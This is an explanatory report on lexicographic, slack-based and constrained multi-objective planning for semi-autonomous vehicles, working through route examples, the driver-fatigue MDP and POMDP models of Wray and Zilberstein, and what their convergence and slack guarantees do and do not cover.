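# Multi-objective planning in semi-autonomous vehicles and robots: lexicographic and constraint-based methods, and what they guaranteed

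## What does it mean to rank a robot's objectives instead of adding them up?

Multi-objective planning is the area of artificial intelligence and robotics concerned with machines that pursue several aims at once. A delivery robot should arrive soon, save its battery and keep clear of people. A car should do the same and also obey traffic law. The planner is the software that chooses what the machine does next, and an objective is a quantity it tries to minimize or maximize, such as travel time or expected harm. A single plan is seldom best for every objective, so a designer has to decide how the planner trades one against another. A common method is to multiply each objective by a weight and add the results. The alternatives are to rank the objectives or to turn some of them into limits.

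Planning gets harder when a person shares the work. *Building Strong Semi-Autonomous Systems* (Zilberstein, 2015) uses the term semi-autonomous for systems that can operate alone under some conditions but cannot always finish the whole task without human help. Its examples include a robot vacuum cleaner that cannot climb to the next floor and the Mars rover Curiosity, which enters a safe mode when it detects certain irregularities and waits for engineers on Earth. A semi-autonomous vehicle needs a human to drive, supervise or take over for part of the trip. That person can get tired, react late and make mistakes, so the planner has to consider the driver's condition as well as travel time.

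*Multi-Objective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences* (Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib, 2015) uses the example of a car that can drive itself only on main roads and highways. The quickest way home may run through side streets, where the driver must steer, while a longer highway route lets the car drive itself. An alert driver would naturally take the quick route, but for an exhausted driver it is probably the more dangerous of the two.

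### States, actions, policies and values

Much of the theory describes such a trip as a Markov decision process (MDP), a model with four parts. The states are the possible situations, for example "at this intersection, driver tired, self-driving off". The actions are the choices available in each state, here which road to take and whether to switch self-driving on. Transition probabilities give the chance that an action leads to each possible next state, including the chance that an attentive driver becomes tired by the next intersection. Rewards, or costs, assign each step one number per objective.

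A policy is a rule that gives the action, or the probabilities of the actions, for each state. Unlike a route, it also specifies what the car will do if the driver tires halfway. A policy's value for one objective is the expected total reward or cost of following it from a given state, which is the average over all the ways the trip might unfold, weighted by probability. With a single objective, the planner picks the policy with the best value. With two objectives, each policy has a pair of values, and one policy may be better on the first objective but worse on the second, so the planner needs a rule for comparing them.

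### One trip, three routes

Suppose a tired driver wants to get home, and the car's planner must choose exactly one of the three routes it knows. The figures in this example are invented.

| Route | Travel time | Manual driving while tired |
|---|---|---|
| A | 600 s | 240 s |
| B | 606 s | 60 s |
| C | 660 s | 0 s |

A weighted sum, also called a scalarization, turns each row into one number. Suppose the score is travel time + *w* × tired seconds, and the lowest score wins. Route A scores 600 + 240*w*, B scores 606 + 60*w*, and C scores 660 whatever the weight. A wins when *w* is below 1/30, C wins when *w* is above 0.9, and B wins in between. The weight is an exchange rate between travel time and tired seconds. At *w* = 1/30, the designer accepts one extra second of travel to remove 30 tired seconds; at 0.9, the designer accepts 54 extra seconds to remove 60. Few people know what rate they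 would use, and Wray and colleagues say that choosing weights is often too onerous in practice.

One way to avoid setting weights is to find the Pareto-optimal plans first and choose among them later. A plan is Pareto-optimal if no other plan is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. All three routes are Pareto-optimal. A fourth route of 620 s with 90 s of tired driving would not be, since B is better on both objectives. Yi, Goodrich and Seppi's *MORRF* presents an algorithm that searches for the whole Pareto-optimal set of robot paths, where the objectives might be a short path, low risk and much information gathered. Finding this set rules out bad plans, but somebody must still choose from the rest, and a car at a junction can't wait for people to discuss the options.

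With constraints, the designer sets limits on some objectives and optimises another. If the designer allows at most 100 s of tired driving, route A is ruled out, and B is the faster of the two remaining routes. A constrained MDP optimises one objective while keeping the expected totals of the others under fixed limits. A plan may never break a hard constraint, but it may break a soft one for a penalty. The violation variable is the amount by which a controller breaks a soft constraint.

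The last method is the lexicographic order, which works like the order of words in a dictionary. The planner compares two plans on the most important objective and considers the second only if they tie exactly on the first, and so on down the list. Du, Zhou and Schoellig (2026), in *Hierarchical Task Model Predictive Control for Sequential Mobile Manipulation Tasks*, give the usual procedure. The planner finds the best achievable result on the first objective, adds a constraint that later steps must not worsen it, optimises the second objective under that constraint, and continues down the list. This procedure returns route A if time ranks first and route C if tired driving ranks first, but never B, the route most people would probably choose.

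### Why exact ties matter

Under the first ranking, the planner rejects Route B because it is six seconds slower. It would also reject Route B for being a tenth of a second slower, even though the faster route keeps a tired driver at the wheel for three more minutes. Travel time varies almost continuously from route to route, so two good routes hardly ever tie exactly, and the second objective hardly ever affects the choice. A planner given five objectives in strict order may therefore act only on the first.

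Ranking objectives strictly means that no gain in a lower objective can make up for a loss in a higher one. The standard theory of rational choice, due to von Neumann and Morgenstern, includes an axiom called continuity. Given a best, a middling and a worst outcome, some gamble between the best and the worst must be exactly as attractive as getting the middling one for certain. Hausner proved in 1954 that if a decision maker drops continuity and keeps the other axioms, expected utility still describes the preferences, but the utilities may become lists of numbers compared lexicographically. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) builds on this theorem. Under its "safety first" axiom, any probability above zero of the critically unsafe outcome makes a gamble worse than every safe one. A car that strictly ranked the probability of a crash first would never drive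 if it could stay parked without risk.

Strict ranking works as intended in problems where options tie on the higher-ranked objective. Shakerinava and colleagues use a small grid in which a robot leaving a coloured square faces a 0.1 probability of an unsafe event. From one starting square the left-hand path is safer, so the robot takes it and forgoes a high reward on the right. From another square both directions are equally safe, and the robot goes right for the reward. *A Lexicographic Search Method for Multi-Objective Motion Planning* gives higher rank to costs such as exposure to a threat, which is zero along many stretches of a path, and lower-ranked costs decide among those stretches. A robot's build can also create ties. Du and colleagues tested an arm on a moving base with nine degrees of freedom, more than its hand needs to follow a given path. Many motions keep the hand on that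 path equally well, so the controller uses the remaining freedom to drive the base towards its next goal. A road network has no such spare freedom when travel time is ranked first.

### Slack

The usual remedy is slack, the loss on a higher-ranked objective that the designer permits so that a lower one can improve. With time ranked first, a best possible time of 600 s and 10 s of slack, the planner keeps every route of at most 610 s and takes the one with the least tired driving, which is route B. The size of the slack matters as much as the ranking. The planner chooses A if the slack is below 6 s, B from 6 s up to just under 60 s, and C from 60 s on, where the second-ranked objective determines the choice.

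Miura, Wray and Zilberstein (2022), in *Heuristic Search for SSPs with Lexicographic Preferences over Multiple Costs*, write the rule for any number of objectives. Let *V*ᵢ be a policy's expected total cost on objective *i*, measured from the start of the trip, and let δᵢ be the slack on that objective. The planner minimises the last cost subject to

*V*ᵢ − *V*ᵢ* ≤ δᵢ for every higher-ranked objective *i*.

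Here *V*₁* is the best value that the first objective can reach on its own, *V*₂* is the best that the second can reach while the first stays within its slack, and so on. Each stage is a constrained problem whose limits come from the stages before it. *Multi-Objective Policy Gradients with Topological Constraints* (2022) shows how the two methods are related by drawing objectives as points joined by arrows, with a permitted loss on each arrow. The arrows form a chain in a lexicographic problem and a fan in a constrained one.

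Slack sets a limit relative to the best achievable value, while a constraint sets a fixed limit. Suppose that roadworks add 300 s to every route. The best time is now 900 s, a slack of 10 s allows anything up to 910 s, and the planner still picks B. A fixed limit of 610 s would leave it with no route. Miura and colleagues count this as an advantage of the lexicographic model, which has a solution under fairly mild assumptions, whereas a constrained model has none if its limit is too tight. But it is a weakness when the quantity being limited is dangerous above a fixed level. If the least tiring route home needs 500 s of manual driving, a slack of 60 s on tired driving permits 560 s, while a fixed limit of 100 s would show that no acceptable trip exists.

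Control engineers often call the violation variable above a "slack variable." It measures how far a controller has gone past a limit, whereas slack in this report means a loss that the designer permits in advance.

### Where the idea came from

Ranked objectives entered planning through operations research. The standard technique there, dynamic programming, solves a multi-step problem stage by stage, and it had relied on a numerical objective. Mitten's *Preference Order Dynamic Programming* (1974) replaced the number with preference relations and gave conditions under which the stage-by-stage procedure still finds an optimal sequence of decisions. Mitten had in mind the design of facilities and public projects, with a computer presenting the alternatives at each stage and a person choosing the best. The attributes to compare might be cost, return and risk, according to Henig (1994), who also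 lists an earlier step in this direction by Brown and Strauch in 1965. In 1975 Sobel extended Mitten's approach, by then known as ordinal dynamic programming, from processes with a last stage to processes without one.

Gábor, Kalmár and Szepesvári (1998), in *Multi-Criteria Reinforcement Learning*, applied ranked objectives to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns a policy by trial and error. Their example is a donkey between two plates of food. If it walks to one plate, a thief may take the other, and because it cannot bear to lose either, it stays put and starves. The proposed compromise is to lose as few plates as possible while eating enough to survive. The first criterion counts food only up to the amount needed for survival, so every policy that keeps the donkey alive scores the same on it, and the second criterion, plates lost, can decide among them. Gábor and colleagues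 use this cap because lower criteria are useful only when the main one has several solutions.

Later work calls this a threshold. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) has the user set a threshold for every objective except the last, and ignores any improvement beyond it. On the three routes, a planner that treats all times up to 610 s as equal picks B, just as it does with 10 s of slack. If the roadworks pushed every route past 610 s, the threshold would create no ties, and the planner would go back to picking the fastest route.

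Mouaddib (2004) applied multi-objective planning to robots in *Multi-objective decision-theoretic path planning*, modelling a robot's path as an MDP whose value has several dimensions, for cases where one number could hardly express a path's worth. He examined preference-based methods and methods from egalitarian social welfare, a theory of fair division. Wray and colleagues describe his ordering as strict. Their 2015 model, the lexicographic MDP, added slack and let the ranking change with the state, so that a tired driver and an alert one can have different priorities.

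### What a guarantee covers

Papers in this field use the word "guarantee" for quite different things. Most of the values above are expectations, and an average can stay within its limit while single trips go far beyond it. For example, under the limit of 100 s of tired driving, a planner that can choose at random could send the car along A on two trips in nine and along B on the other seven. Tired driving then averages exactly 100 s and travel time about 604.7 s. That is slightly faster than always taking B, so it is the better policy under a constrained MDP, but the tired driver steers for 240 s on each trip along A.

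Miura and colleagues show that slack also limits only the average cost across runs. In their smallest example, one path has a cost of 0 on the first objective and 1 on the second, and the other path has these costs reversed. With a slack of 0.3 on the first objective, the best policy takes the second path with probability 0.3. The cost on the first objective is then 0.3 on average, but either 0 or 1 in any single run. The average may be all that matters for energy use over a year of driving, but a guarantee about harm to a person should cover every run, or at least the probability of a bad one.

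A proof that an algorithm finds the best policy of an MDP also applies only to the model. It holds whether or not the transition probabilities match any real driver, and a simulation that draws its events from those same probabilities cannot reveal a mismatch. In shared control, Zilberstein calls a system strong if it plans with human help in mind and always maintains a safe state, and adds that this ability is "relative to a given model of human actions". He thinks a realistic model would include delays and errors. Finding out whether it includes enough of them requires observing actual drivers.

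The order of the objectives determines what a guarantee protects. Zilberstein proposed ranking cost below the requirement that the system can still reach its goal, with human help if necessary. In Wray and colleagues' driving example, travel time ranks first while the driver is attentive, and fatigue ranks first once the driver is tired. The planner may add up to 10 s to the expected travel time to favour roads where the car can drive itself. Neither cost includes collisions. A theorem that keeps the first objective within 10 s of its best value therefore protects an alert driver's arrival time. In choosing these costs, the designers assumed a link from fatigue to crashes.

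## How did the first lexicographic planners route a car whose driver may be tired?

The lexicographic MDP that Wray and colleagues published in 2015 has seven components. The first three are the states, actions and transition probabilities of an ordinary MDP. The fourth is a list of reward functions and the fifth a list of slacks, each with one entry per objective. The sixth divides the states into groups, with each state in exactly one group, and the seventh gives each group its own strict ranking of the objectives.

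The driving example has two groups of states, one for an attentive driver and one for a tired driver. When the driver tires, the car moves from the first group to the second, and the ranking of objectives changes. Each objective has its own slack, so travel time can have some and fatigue none. Wray and colleagues describe a similar arrangement for a factory, which might put quality first, without slack, at critical steps of production and cost first, with some slack, at less important ones. They accept that constrained MDPs are potentially more general, but argue that their own model can express a useful range of preferences without making computation much harder.

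Trips in the model have no fixed length, so it multiplies a reward *t* steps ahead by γᵗ, where γ is a discount factor below 1. A policy's value for an objective is the expected sum of these discounted rewards.

### Solving one objective after another

The planning algorithm, lexicographic value iteration, extends a method that Bellman published in 1957. Ordinary value iteration starts from a guess at the value of each state. It recomputes each value as the reward of the best action plus the discounted value of the states to which that action leads, and repeats this until the values almost stop changing. To find the best action it compares

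*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) = Σ *T*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) [*R*ᵢ(*s*, *a*, *s*′) + γ*V*ᵢ(*s*′)],

where the sum runs over the possible next states *s*′ and *T* gives their probabilities. This is the value, for objective *i*, of taking action *a* in state *s* and acting as well as possible afterwards.

With ranked objectives, the algorithm first does this for the top objective alone. In each state it then keeps only the actions that come within a small allowance ηᵢ of the best one:

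*A*ᵢ₊₁(*s*) = { *a* in *A*ᵢ(*s*) : max *Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*′) − *Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) ≤ ηᵢ }.

The algorithm runs value iteration again for the second objective, choosing only among the remaining actions. It then trims those actions and repeats the process for each lower-ranked objective in turn.

In an example with invented figures, an attentive driver reaches a junction with three exits. The expected remaining time is 300.0 s by the first exit, 300.6 s by the second and 304.0 s by the third. With an allowance of 1 s, the planner discards the third exit, even if it leads to a highway where the driver would never have to steer while tired. It then picks whichever of the other two is expected to involve less driving while tired.

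The allowance ηᵢ is smaller than the slack δᵢ because a policy may use the allowance at every junction. Wray and colleagues set ηᵢ = (1 − γ)δᵢ. If a policy loses η at every step, the discounted losses η + γη + γ²η + … add up to η/(1 − γ), which equals δ. With γ = 0.9, a slack of 10 s becomes an allowance of 1 s per junction. In his doctoral thesis, *Abstractions in Reasoning for Long-Term Autonomy* (2019), Wray concedes that this state-by-state test can rule out more policies than the slack would.

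When the states fall into several groups, the algorithm updates one group at a time, holding the values of all other states fixed. It repeats the full round with the new values until they barely change. The time estimate for an attentive driver therefore accounts for the slower roads that the planner will choose if the driver tires on the way.

### When the values settle

Within one group, the convergence proof is close to the standard one. Each update is a contraction, meaning it shrinks the largest gap between any two sets of values to at most γ times its size. The values therefore approach the same fixed point from any first guess.

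This argument can fail between groups. A change in one group's values can alter the best actions in another, and the second group's new values can then disturb the first. Wray and colleagues rule this out by assuming "proper partitions," meaning that the group responsible for the largest error converges first and then stays fixed. Under that assumption, they prove that the whole algorithm converges to a unique fixed point. They give no general test for whether a model satisfies the assumption. Their example is a problem with goal states, in which the group without the goal depends on the values of the group that contains it.

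The driving model fits the assumption well because a tired driver in it never recovers. In the formulas in Wray's thesis, the values of the tired states do not depend on the attentive states, so the algorithm can solve the tired group first and the attentive group afterwards. If the model included a rest stop that restored the driver, each group would depend on the other, and the designer would have to check the assumption before relying on the theorem.

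Wray and colleagues also show that the finished policy is a Nash equilibrium if each group of states is treated as a player whose strategy is the policy for those states. In a Nash equilibrium, no player gains by changing only its own strategy. This doesn't guarantee the best plan for the whole trip, since another combination of strategies may be better for every player.

### Ten city maps

The experiment used OpenStreetMap data for sections of ten American cities. Each state consists of the previous and current intersections, which together give the direction of travel, plus whether the driver is tired and whether self-driving is on. New York, the largest map, had 3,608 states, or 902 pairs of intersections with four combinations of tiredness and self-driving each, so it covered only a small part of the city. At each intersection the planner chooses a road and, if the speed limit on that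 road is at least 30 mph, whether the car drives itself.

An attentive driver has a 0.1 probability of becoming tired at each step. On average this takes ten intersections, and after seven the driver is more likely to be tired than not. Wray and colleagues cite research on monitoring fatigue to motivate the model, but they give no source for this number. In the thesis's version of the formula, the driver is as likely to tire on a short block as on a long stretch of highway, and is just as likely to tire when the car is driving.

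The time penalty for a road is the seconds spent on it, plus 5 s for traffic lights, turns and slow traffic. The fatigue penalty also grows with time on the road, but only when the driver is tired and self-driving is off. Otherwise it is a tiny amount, ε. Both penalties are zero at the destination. While the driver is attentive and time ranks first, fatigue affects the route mainly through the chance that the driver will tire later. The 10 s of slack applies only to time, and Wray and colleagues describe the tired driver's preference for low fatigue as having no slack.

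These costs can keep the car from ever arriving if the destination is on a side street. A tired driver must steer the last stretch, which might cost 20 s of fatigue. Suppose that ε is 0.01, γ is 0.99, and the map contains a loop of roads on which the car can drive itself. Circling there forever costs 0.01/(1 − 0.99) = 1, so a planner that ranks fatigue strictly first would keep the car circling. Wray and colleagues do not report values for ε or γ, or discuss this case. Zilberstein's proposal to rank cost below the ability to reach the goal would rule out endless circling, but reaching the goal is not one of the two objectives here.

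Wray and colleagues show their policy on a map of the streets north of Boston Common, with one set of arrows at the intersections for an attentive driver and another for a tired one. The attentive driver gets a more direct route, and the tired driver gets a longer one on which the car can drive itself. The ranking thus produced the behaviour its designers wanted. They do not report how much longer the second route took or how much tired driving it avoided.

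They measured computing time instead, comparing lexicographic value iteration with ordinary value iteration on a weighted sum. They ran the lexicographic version on both a laptop's main processor (CPU) and its graphics processor (GPU), which can update many states at once. The table gives times in seconds for half of the maps.

| Map | States | Weighted sum | Lexicographic, CPU | Lexicographic, GPU |
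|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago | 400 | 1.5 | 3.3 | 3.9 |
| Austin | 1,880 | 99.4 | 433.3 | 29.8 |
| Los Angeles | 2,188 | 118.7 | 273.5 | 37.8 |
| Boston | 2,764 | 10,595.5 | 11,480.9 | 393.2 |
| New York | 3,608 | 14,521.8 | 16,218.5 | 525.7 |

On the CPU, ranking the objectives added 12 per cent to the time for New York but more than quadrupled the time for Austin. The GPU was about 30 times faster than the CPU on the three slowest maps, but slightly slower on Chicago's. The number of states does not reliably predict the time needed: San Francisco has fewer states than Los Angeles but took longer on the CPU, at 4,686 s. Computing a policy for one destination in New York took four and a half hours on the CPU and just under nine minutes on the GPU. On the road, the car would only look up the action for its current state, but a new destination would need a new calculation. The weighted sum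 was always faster on the CPU, but Wray and colleagues prove that it can miss the lexicographic policy.

### When the car can't be sure that the driver is tired

The first model assumes that the car knows its driver's condition. Wray and Zilberstein dropped this assumption in *Multi-Objective POMDPs with Lexicographic Reward Preferences* (2015). They used a partially observable MDP (POMDP), in which the planner receives noisy observations instead of seeing the full state. The car still knows its position and whether self-driving is on. A monitor, such as an eye tracker, reports the driver as "attentive" or "tired" at each step and is right 75 per cent of the time.

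The planner tracks the probability that the driver is tired, called its belief. At each intersection it first raises the belief to allow for the chance that the driver has just become tired, then updates it using the monitor's reading. A belief of 50 per cent rises to 55 per cent before the reading. If the monitor reports "tired", the new belief is 0.75 × 0.55 divided by (0.75 × 0.55 + 0.25 × 0.45), or 79 per cent. If it reports "attentive", the belief drops to 29 per cent. Even an unbroken run of "attentive" readings cannot bring it below about 5.6 per cent, because the driver may have become tired since the previous reading.

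This arithmetic treats the monitor's errors as independent across intersections. An eye tracker that misreads a driver in sunglasses may well repeat the mistake for the whole trip, and the planner would assign more and more probability to the wrong driver state.

A policy now needs an action for every belief, and there are infinitely many beliefs. The value of a plan changes linearly with the belief. If a plan takes 40 s with an attentive driver and 100 s with a tired one, its expected time is 70 s when the two are equally likely. A solver can therefore store each plan as a list of its values in each state, called an α-vector, and use the plan that is best at the current belief. Solving exactly takes too much computation on all but small problems, so point-based solvers work with a finite sample of beliefs. The lexicographic version optimizes the first objective at the sampled beliefs, keeps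 the actions within the allowance at each one, and then optimizes the second objective using only those actions.

Sampling introduces an error. The values at the sampled beliefs are only approximate, so the solver may keep actions that use more than the permitted slack. Wray and Zilberstein compensate by reducing the allowance:

η = max{0, (1 − γ)δ − *d*(*R*max − *R*min)/(1 − γ)}.

Here *R*max − *R*min is the range of single-step rewards, and *d* is the largest distance from any possible belief to the nearest sampled one. As the sample becomes denser, *d* shrinks towards zero and the formula approaches the one for the fully observable model.

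In practice, the correction can use up all of the slack. If the rewards range over 60 s, γ is 0.9 and the slack is 10 s, the uncorrected allowance is 1 s and the correction is 600*d*, so some allowance remains only if *d* is below 1/600. With evenly spaced beliefs, the planner would need more than 600 levels of tiredness for every position and self-driving setting. The experiments used five, judging from the numbers of states and beliefs that Wray and Zilberstein list.

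In the correction, they replaced *d* with an estimate based on distances among the sampled beliefs, because finding *d* requires solving a linear program, which is a separate optimisation problem. The estimate is never larger than *d*, which makes the allowance more generous than the one in their proof. The printed formula always gives zero, because every sampled belief is its own nearest neighbour, although the code may have handled this differently. The bound they prove therefore does not cover the policies they computed.

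The tests again used maps of the ten cities, this time with 92 to 2,228 states. The largest, Boston, took about 40 minutes on the GPU. Wray and Zilberstein ran the GPU program for 500 steps of planning and the CPU program for 10, then multiplied the CPU times by 50 to compare them. By this estimate, the GPU program was 195 to 585 times faster on the eight maps that both programs solved. They caution that the two programs stored their data differently, and Wray later put the gain with improved code closer to tenfold.

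They also list the expected cost of each policy on both objectives, starting from even odds that the driver is tired. The costs are 67.4 for time and 31.6 for autonomy in Chicago, and 148.0 and 142.2 in Pittsburgh. The table has no figures for the fastest route or for a different slack, so the benefit of the second objective remains unknown.

### What stood in for danger

Neither model includes collisions, or any pedestrians or other vehicles to hit. The self-driving system never fails, and in the thesis's formulas a handover always succeeds at once. Wray and colleagues still conclude that their policies maximise "driver safety" by favouring self-driving roads when the driver is fatigued. That conclusion holds only if the car drives more safely on a main road than a tired person does on a side street, which the experiment could not test.

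The second paper's proxy for danger is even less direct. Its autonomy cost applies both when a tired driver steers and when an alert driver steers on a road where the car could have driven itself. The formula in Wray's thesis penalizes each second of either equally. The objective therefore rewards use of the self-driving system as well as protection from fatigue.

Wray and Zilberstein rank travel time first and autonomy second for all beliefs, and leave rankings that change with the belief to future work. They explain that such rankings had previously needed the partition assumption. Their algorithm converges without that assumption, but the model no longer puts fatigue first when the driver is tired.

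Suppose the driver is certainly tired, and a route on which the car drives itself throughout takes 90 s longer than the fastest route, which the driver must steer. The 2015 model with two rankings chooses the slower route. The partially observable model can choose it only if the slack on travel time is at least 90 s, and Wray and Zilberstein do not report the slack they used. A better monitor would not help, because travel time in their model does not depend on the driver's condition. Apart from sampling error, the planner discards the same slow roads whether it puts the chance of tiredness at 10 or 90 per cent. Wray also ranks time first throughout his thesis, where he notes that without slack a tired driver and an attentive one would get the same route.

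Both studies are more than a decade old, and both computed policies on maps without putting them in a vehicle. Wray's thesis describes a self-driving prototype on public roads, but that demonstration tested a different method, for deciding how to act around other vehicles and pedestrians at intersections. Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein later applied ranking with slack to side effects that a designer's model leaves out, using feedback to learn a penalty for them while the system operates.

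## What does slack guarantee, and what does it cost?

A designer who gives travel time 10 s of slack wants the trip to take at most 10 s longer than necessary, and wants the planner to use that extra time to reduce tired driving as much as possible. Wray and colleagues proved in 2015 that lexicographic value iteration stays within the slack on the top-ranked objective. They did not prove that it uses the slack well, and on some problems it uses hardly any.

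### The bound of 2015

The proof compares two values of the same state *s*. *V*(*s*) is the value at which the algorithm settled for one objective. *U*(*s*) is the value that the finished policy achieves on that objective, which can be lower because the policy also serves the objectives further down the list. Every action *a* in the policy has survived the trimming, so it costs at most η compared with the best action:

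*Q*(*s*, *a*) ≥ *V*(*s*) − η.

The left-hand side covers one imperfect choice followed by the best possible behaviour on this objective. The policy may in fact lose another η in each later state, but Wray and colleagues chose η = (1 − γ)δ so that all these discounted losses add up to at most δ. Therefore

*U*(*s*) ≥ *V*(*s*) − δ.

They call this a worst-case guarantee because it assumes the policy uses its full allowance in every state, and they add that designers can relax it.

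The algorithm computes the benchmark *V* itself. For the top-ranked objective, *V* is the true optimum because the algorithm can choose from every action. For the second objective, it can choose only from the actions left after the first trimming. If that trimming removed a much better plan, *V* is poor, and the bound only keeps the policy's value close to it.

The bound also applies to discounted time, so the actual delay can exceed the slack. Suppose γ is 0.99 and a trip has 200 junctions, each connected to the next by two parallel roads, one 0.1 s slower than the other. A policy that always takes the slower road has a discounted loss of 8.7 s, which is within a slack of 10 s, but the driver arrives 20 s later than by the faster roads.

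### How the planner loses route B

Of the three routes home, B takes 6 s longer than A but spares a tired driver three minutes at the wheel. With travel time ranked first and 10 s of slack, the planner should choose B. With γ = 0.99, however, the allowance at each junction is only 0.1 s. If all 6 s of the delay fall on the first road after B splits from A, the loss at that junction is 60 times the allowance. The planner then rejects B and sends the driver along A, although B's total delay is well within the slack.

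Keeping B would require an allowance of 6 s, which corresponds to a slack of 600 s. With that slack, the designer would be guaranteed in advance only that the delay is no longer than the trip itself. The designer could still compute the finished policy's travel time and might find that it loses only six seconds.

A discount factor closer to 1 makes the problem worse by shrinking η towards zero. Dropping the discount and dividing the 10 s equally among 20 junctions would allow 0.5 s at each, which still excludes B. The algorithm divides the slack in advance, but a real trip may need most of it in one place.

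Without slack, testing actions one state at a time can be exact. For problems with a fixed number of steps, Li and Sun (2017), in *Solving Multi-Objective MDP with Lexicographic Preference*, give an algorithm that works backwards from the last step and keeps only the actions that tie exactly for the best value. They prove by induction that the resulting policy is lexicographically optimal. The state-by-state test works because, in these problems, a policy achieves the best total on the first objective if and only if it takes a best action in every state it can reach. With slack, whether a six-second detour is acceptable depends on how much time the car loses elsewhere, so the planner cannot decide by checking one state alone.

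Pineda, Wray and Zilberstein, two of whom had helped design the 2015 algorithm, criticised it later that year in *Revisiting Multi-Objective MDPs with Relaxed Lexicographic Preferences*. According to Miura and colleagues, who call the state-by-state test local action restriction, that paper showed that the algorithm's policies can be arbitrarily worse than optimal. In the route example, if the second cost were a toll instead of tired driving, the planner would take A however high its toll, because it would have discarded B before comparing tolls.

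Li and Sun go further and write that the 2015 algorithm "lacks theoretical guarantee". That is too strong for the top-ranked objective, where the bound holds, but fair for the lower-ranked objectives. Local tests are still used, and *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* defines both an absolute and a relative form of slack for each state.

### One allowance for the whole trip

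Pineda, Wray and Zilberstein proposed applying the slack to the trip's expected total instead. The problem then becomes a sequence of constrained MDPs, in which each limit is the best value from an earlier stage plus that stage's slack. A linear program can solve each stage exactly.

The unknowns in this program are expected visit counts. For each state *s* and action *a*, *x*(*s*, *a*) is the number of times that the car can expect to take *a* in *s* during one trip. In the version that Miura and colleagues give for trips with a destination, the constraints make sure that the counts describe a possible journey:

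- no count is negative;
- the car leaves every intermediate state as often as it enters it;
- it leaves the starting state once more than it enters it;
- it enters the destination once.

The expected total of cost *i* is the sum of *x*(*s*, *a*) *C*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) over all states and actions, where *C*ᵢ is the cost of a single step. This sum is linear in the counts, so each limit on a cost adds one linear inequality. The planner recovers a policy by dividing each count by the total for its state, which gives the probability of taking that action in that state.

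For the three routes, the counts reduce to the probabilities *a*, *b* and *c* of taking each one. The program minimises 240*a* + 60*b* subject to 600*a* + 606*b* + 660*c* ≤ 610. The solution is to take route B with probability 25/27 and route C with probability 2/27. Tired driving then averages 55.6 s per trip, compared with 60 s by B alone, and travel time averages exactly 610 s. However, each trip by C takes a minute longer than the fastest route.

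The exact method recovers the good route but gives up part of the older guarantee. The 2015 bound holds from every state, whereas the limits in the linear program apply only to the average from the start of the trip. If a road closure has a 1 per cent chance of occurring, a plan can lose 1,000 s whenever it occurs and still lose only 10 s on average. By contrast, *Chance-Constrained Control with Lexicographic Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a related method that is conservative because it checks its constraints from each possible initial state.

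A car that replans its route at every junction with a fresh 10 s of slack can lose up to 10 s each time. To keep the total loss within 10 s, its planner would have to track how much slack it had already used.

### Trips that must end

Most trips have a destination, and a second of delay matters as much near the end as near the start. A stochastic shortest-path problem represents both features. It has a starting state and one or more goal states, and the planner minimises the expected total cost of reaching a goal, without discounting.

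Wray, Lui and Pedersen introduced the version with ranked costs in *Engine Activation Planning for Series Hybrid Electric Vehicles* (2021). In a series hybrid, a petrol engine charges a compact battery, and an electric motor drives the wheels. The planner decides when to run the engine. Energy use ranks above how often the engine switches on or off, and some slack on energy lets the planner avoid needless switching. *Scalable Planning Solutions for Autonomous Vehicles*, a page on Wray's research, also lists noise among the costs. Slack on an average suits this problem because using a little more fuel on one trip and a little less on the next does no harm.

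Miura and colleagues supplied the missing theory in 2022. They call a policy proper if it reaches the goal with probability 1. They prove that an optimal proper policy exists if there is at least one proper policy and every improper policy has infinite expected cost on the first objective.

The proof adds one objective at a time. The best policy for the objectives so far also meets the limits of the next linear program, so that program has a solution. The solution has a finite first cost, so it must reach the goal, because any policy that might never arrive would have an infinite first cost.

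Without discounting, the planner can't let the car circle forever on self-driving roads to spare a tired driver. Even a tiny fatigue cost per step adds up to infinity on an endless loop, so the planner has to bring the driver home. If the self-driving roads had a fatigue cost of exactly zero, circling on them would add nothing to the total, and the second assumption would fail.

The same assumption is a problem when avoiding harm is the top objective. If the first cost counts only collisions, a car that stays parked forever incurs zero cost, and the theorem does not apply. Miura and colleagues do allow zero-cost loops in the lower-ranked costs, and give a penalty for hitting an object as an example of such a cost. A designer could satisfy the assumption by adding a small cost per step to the collision cost. But the top objective would then be a weighted sum of harm and time, which is the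 kind of trade-off that ranking was meant to avoid.

### When the first cost is harm

In Miura and colleagues' example of two paths with opposite costs and a slack of 0.3, the best policy has to randomise. A planner restricted to a single path must take the one with zero cost on the first objective, which has a cost of 1.0 on the second. Taking the other path with probability 0.3 lowers the expected second cost to 0.7.

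If the first cost measures harm and a value of 1 means an injury, the numerically better policy injures someone in 30 per cent of runs, even though a harmless path is always available. The planner still ranks harm first throughout and stays within the slack.

Banning randomisation makes planning harder and does not remove the problem. Finding the best deterministic policy is NP-hard, which means nobody knows an algorithm that does it efficiently in every case. Miura and colleagues still see a use for deterministic policies when people need to interpret them. But a deterministic policy can base its choices on chance events. If a traffic light is red on 30 per cent of trips, the rule "take the harmful path when the light is red" produces the same average as the random policy.

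Slack on harm therefore makes sense only as a risk that the designer accepts. If the first objective is to minimize the probability of an injury on one trip, a slack of one in a million permits an average of one extra injury per million trips in return for a gain on some lower objective. A slack of zero would forbid that exchange, but lower objectives would again matter only when plans tie exactly on the first.

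Another option is to compare policies by their bad outcomes, as Li and Sun do. Their planner ranks the possible end states from worst to best and first maximises a low quantile, such as the 5 per cent quantile. This is the worst end state for which the chance of finishing there or somewhere worse is at least 5 per cent. That state is an injury under the random policy above and a safe arrival under the harmless path, so the planner would choose the harmless path.

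Li and Sun show that ordinary planning methods can handle this criterion. They give a reward of 1 for finishing at or above the best achievable quantile and 0 otherwise, so maximising the expected reward maximises the probability of finishing there. Higher quantiles can be added as lower-ranked objectives. The criterion still ignores some differences between plans. With a 5 per cent quantile, for example, a 1 per cent chance of injury does not change the quantile itself, although maximising the reward would reduce the total probability of end states worse than the quantile.

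### Racetracks and rescues

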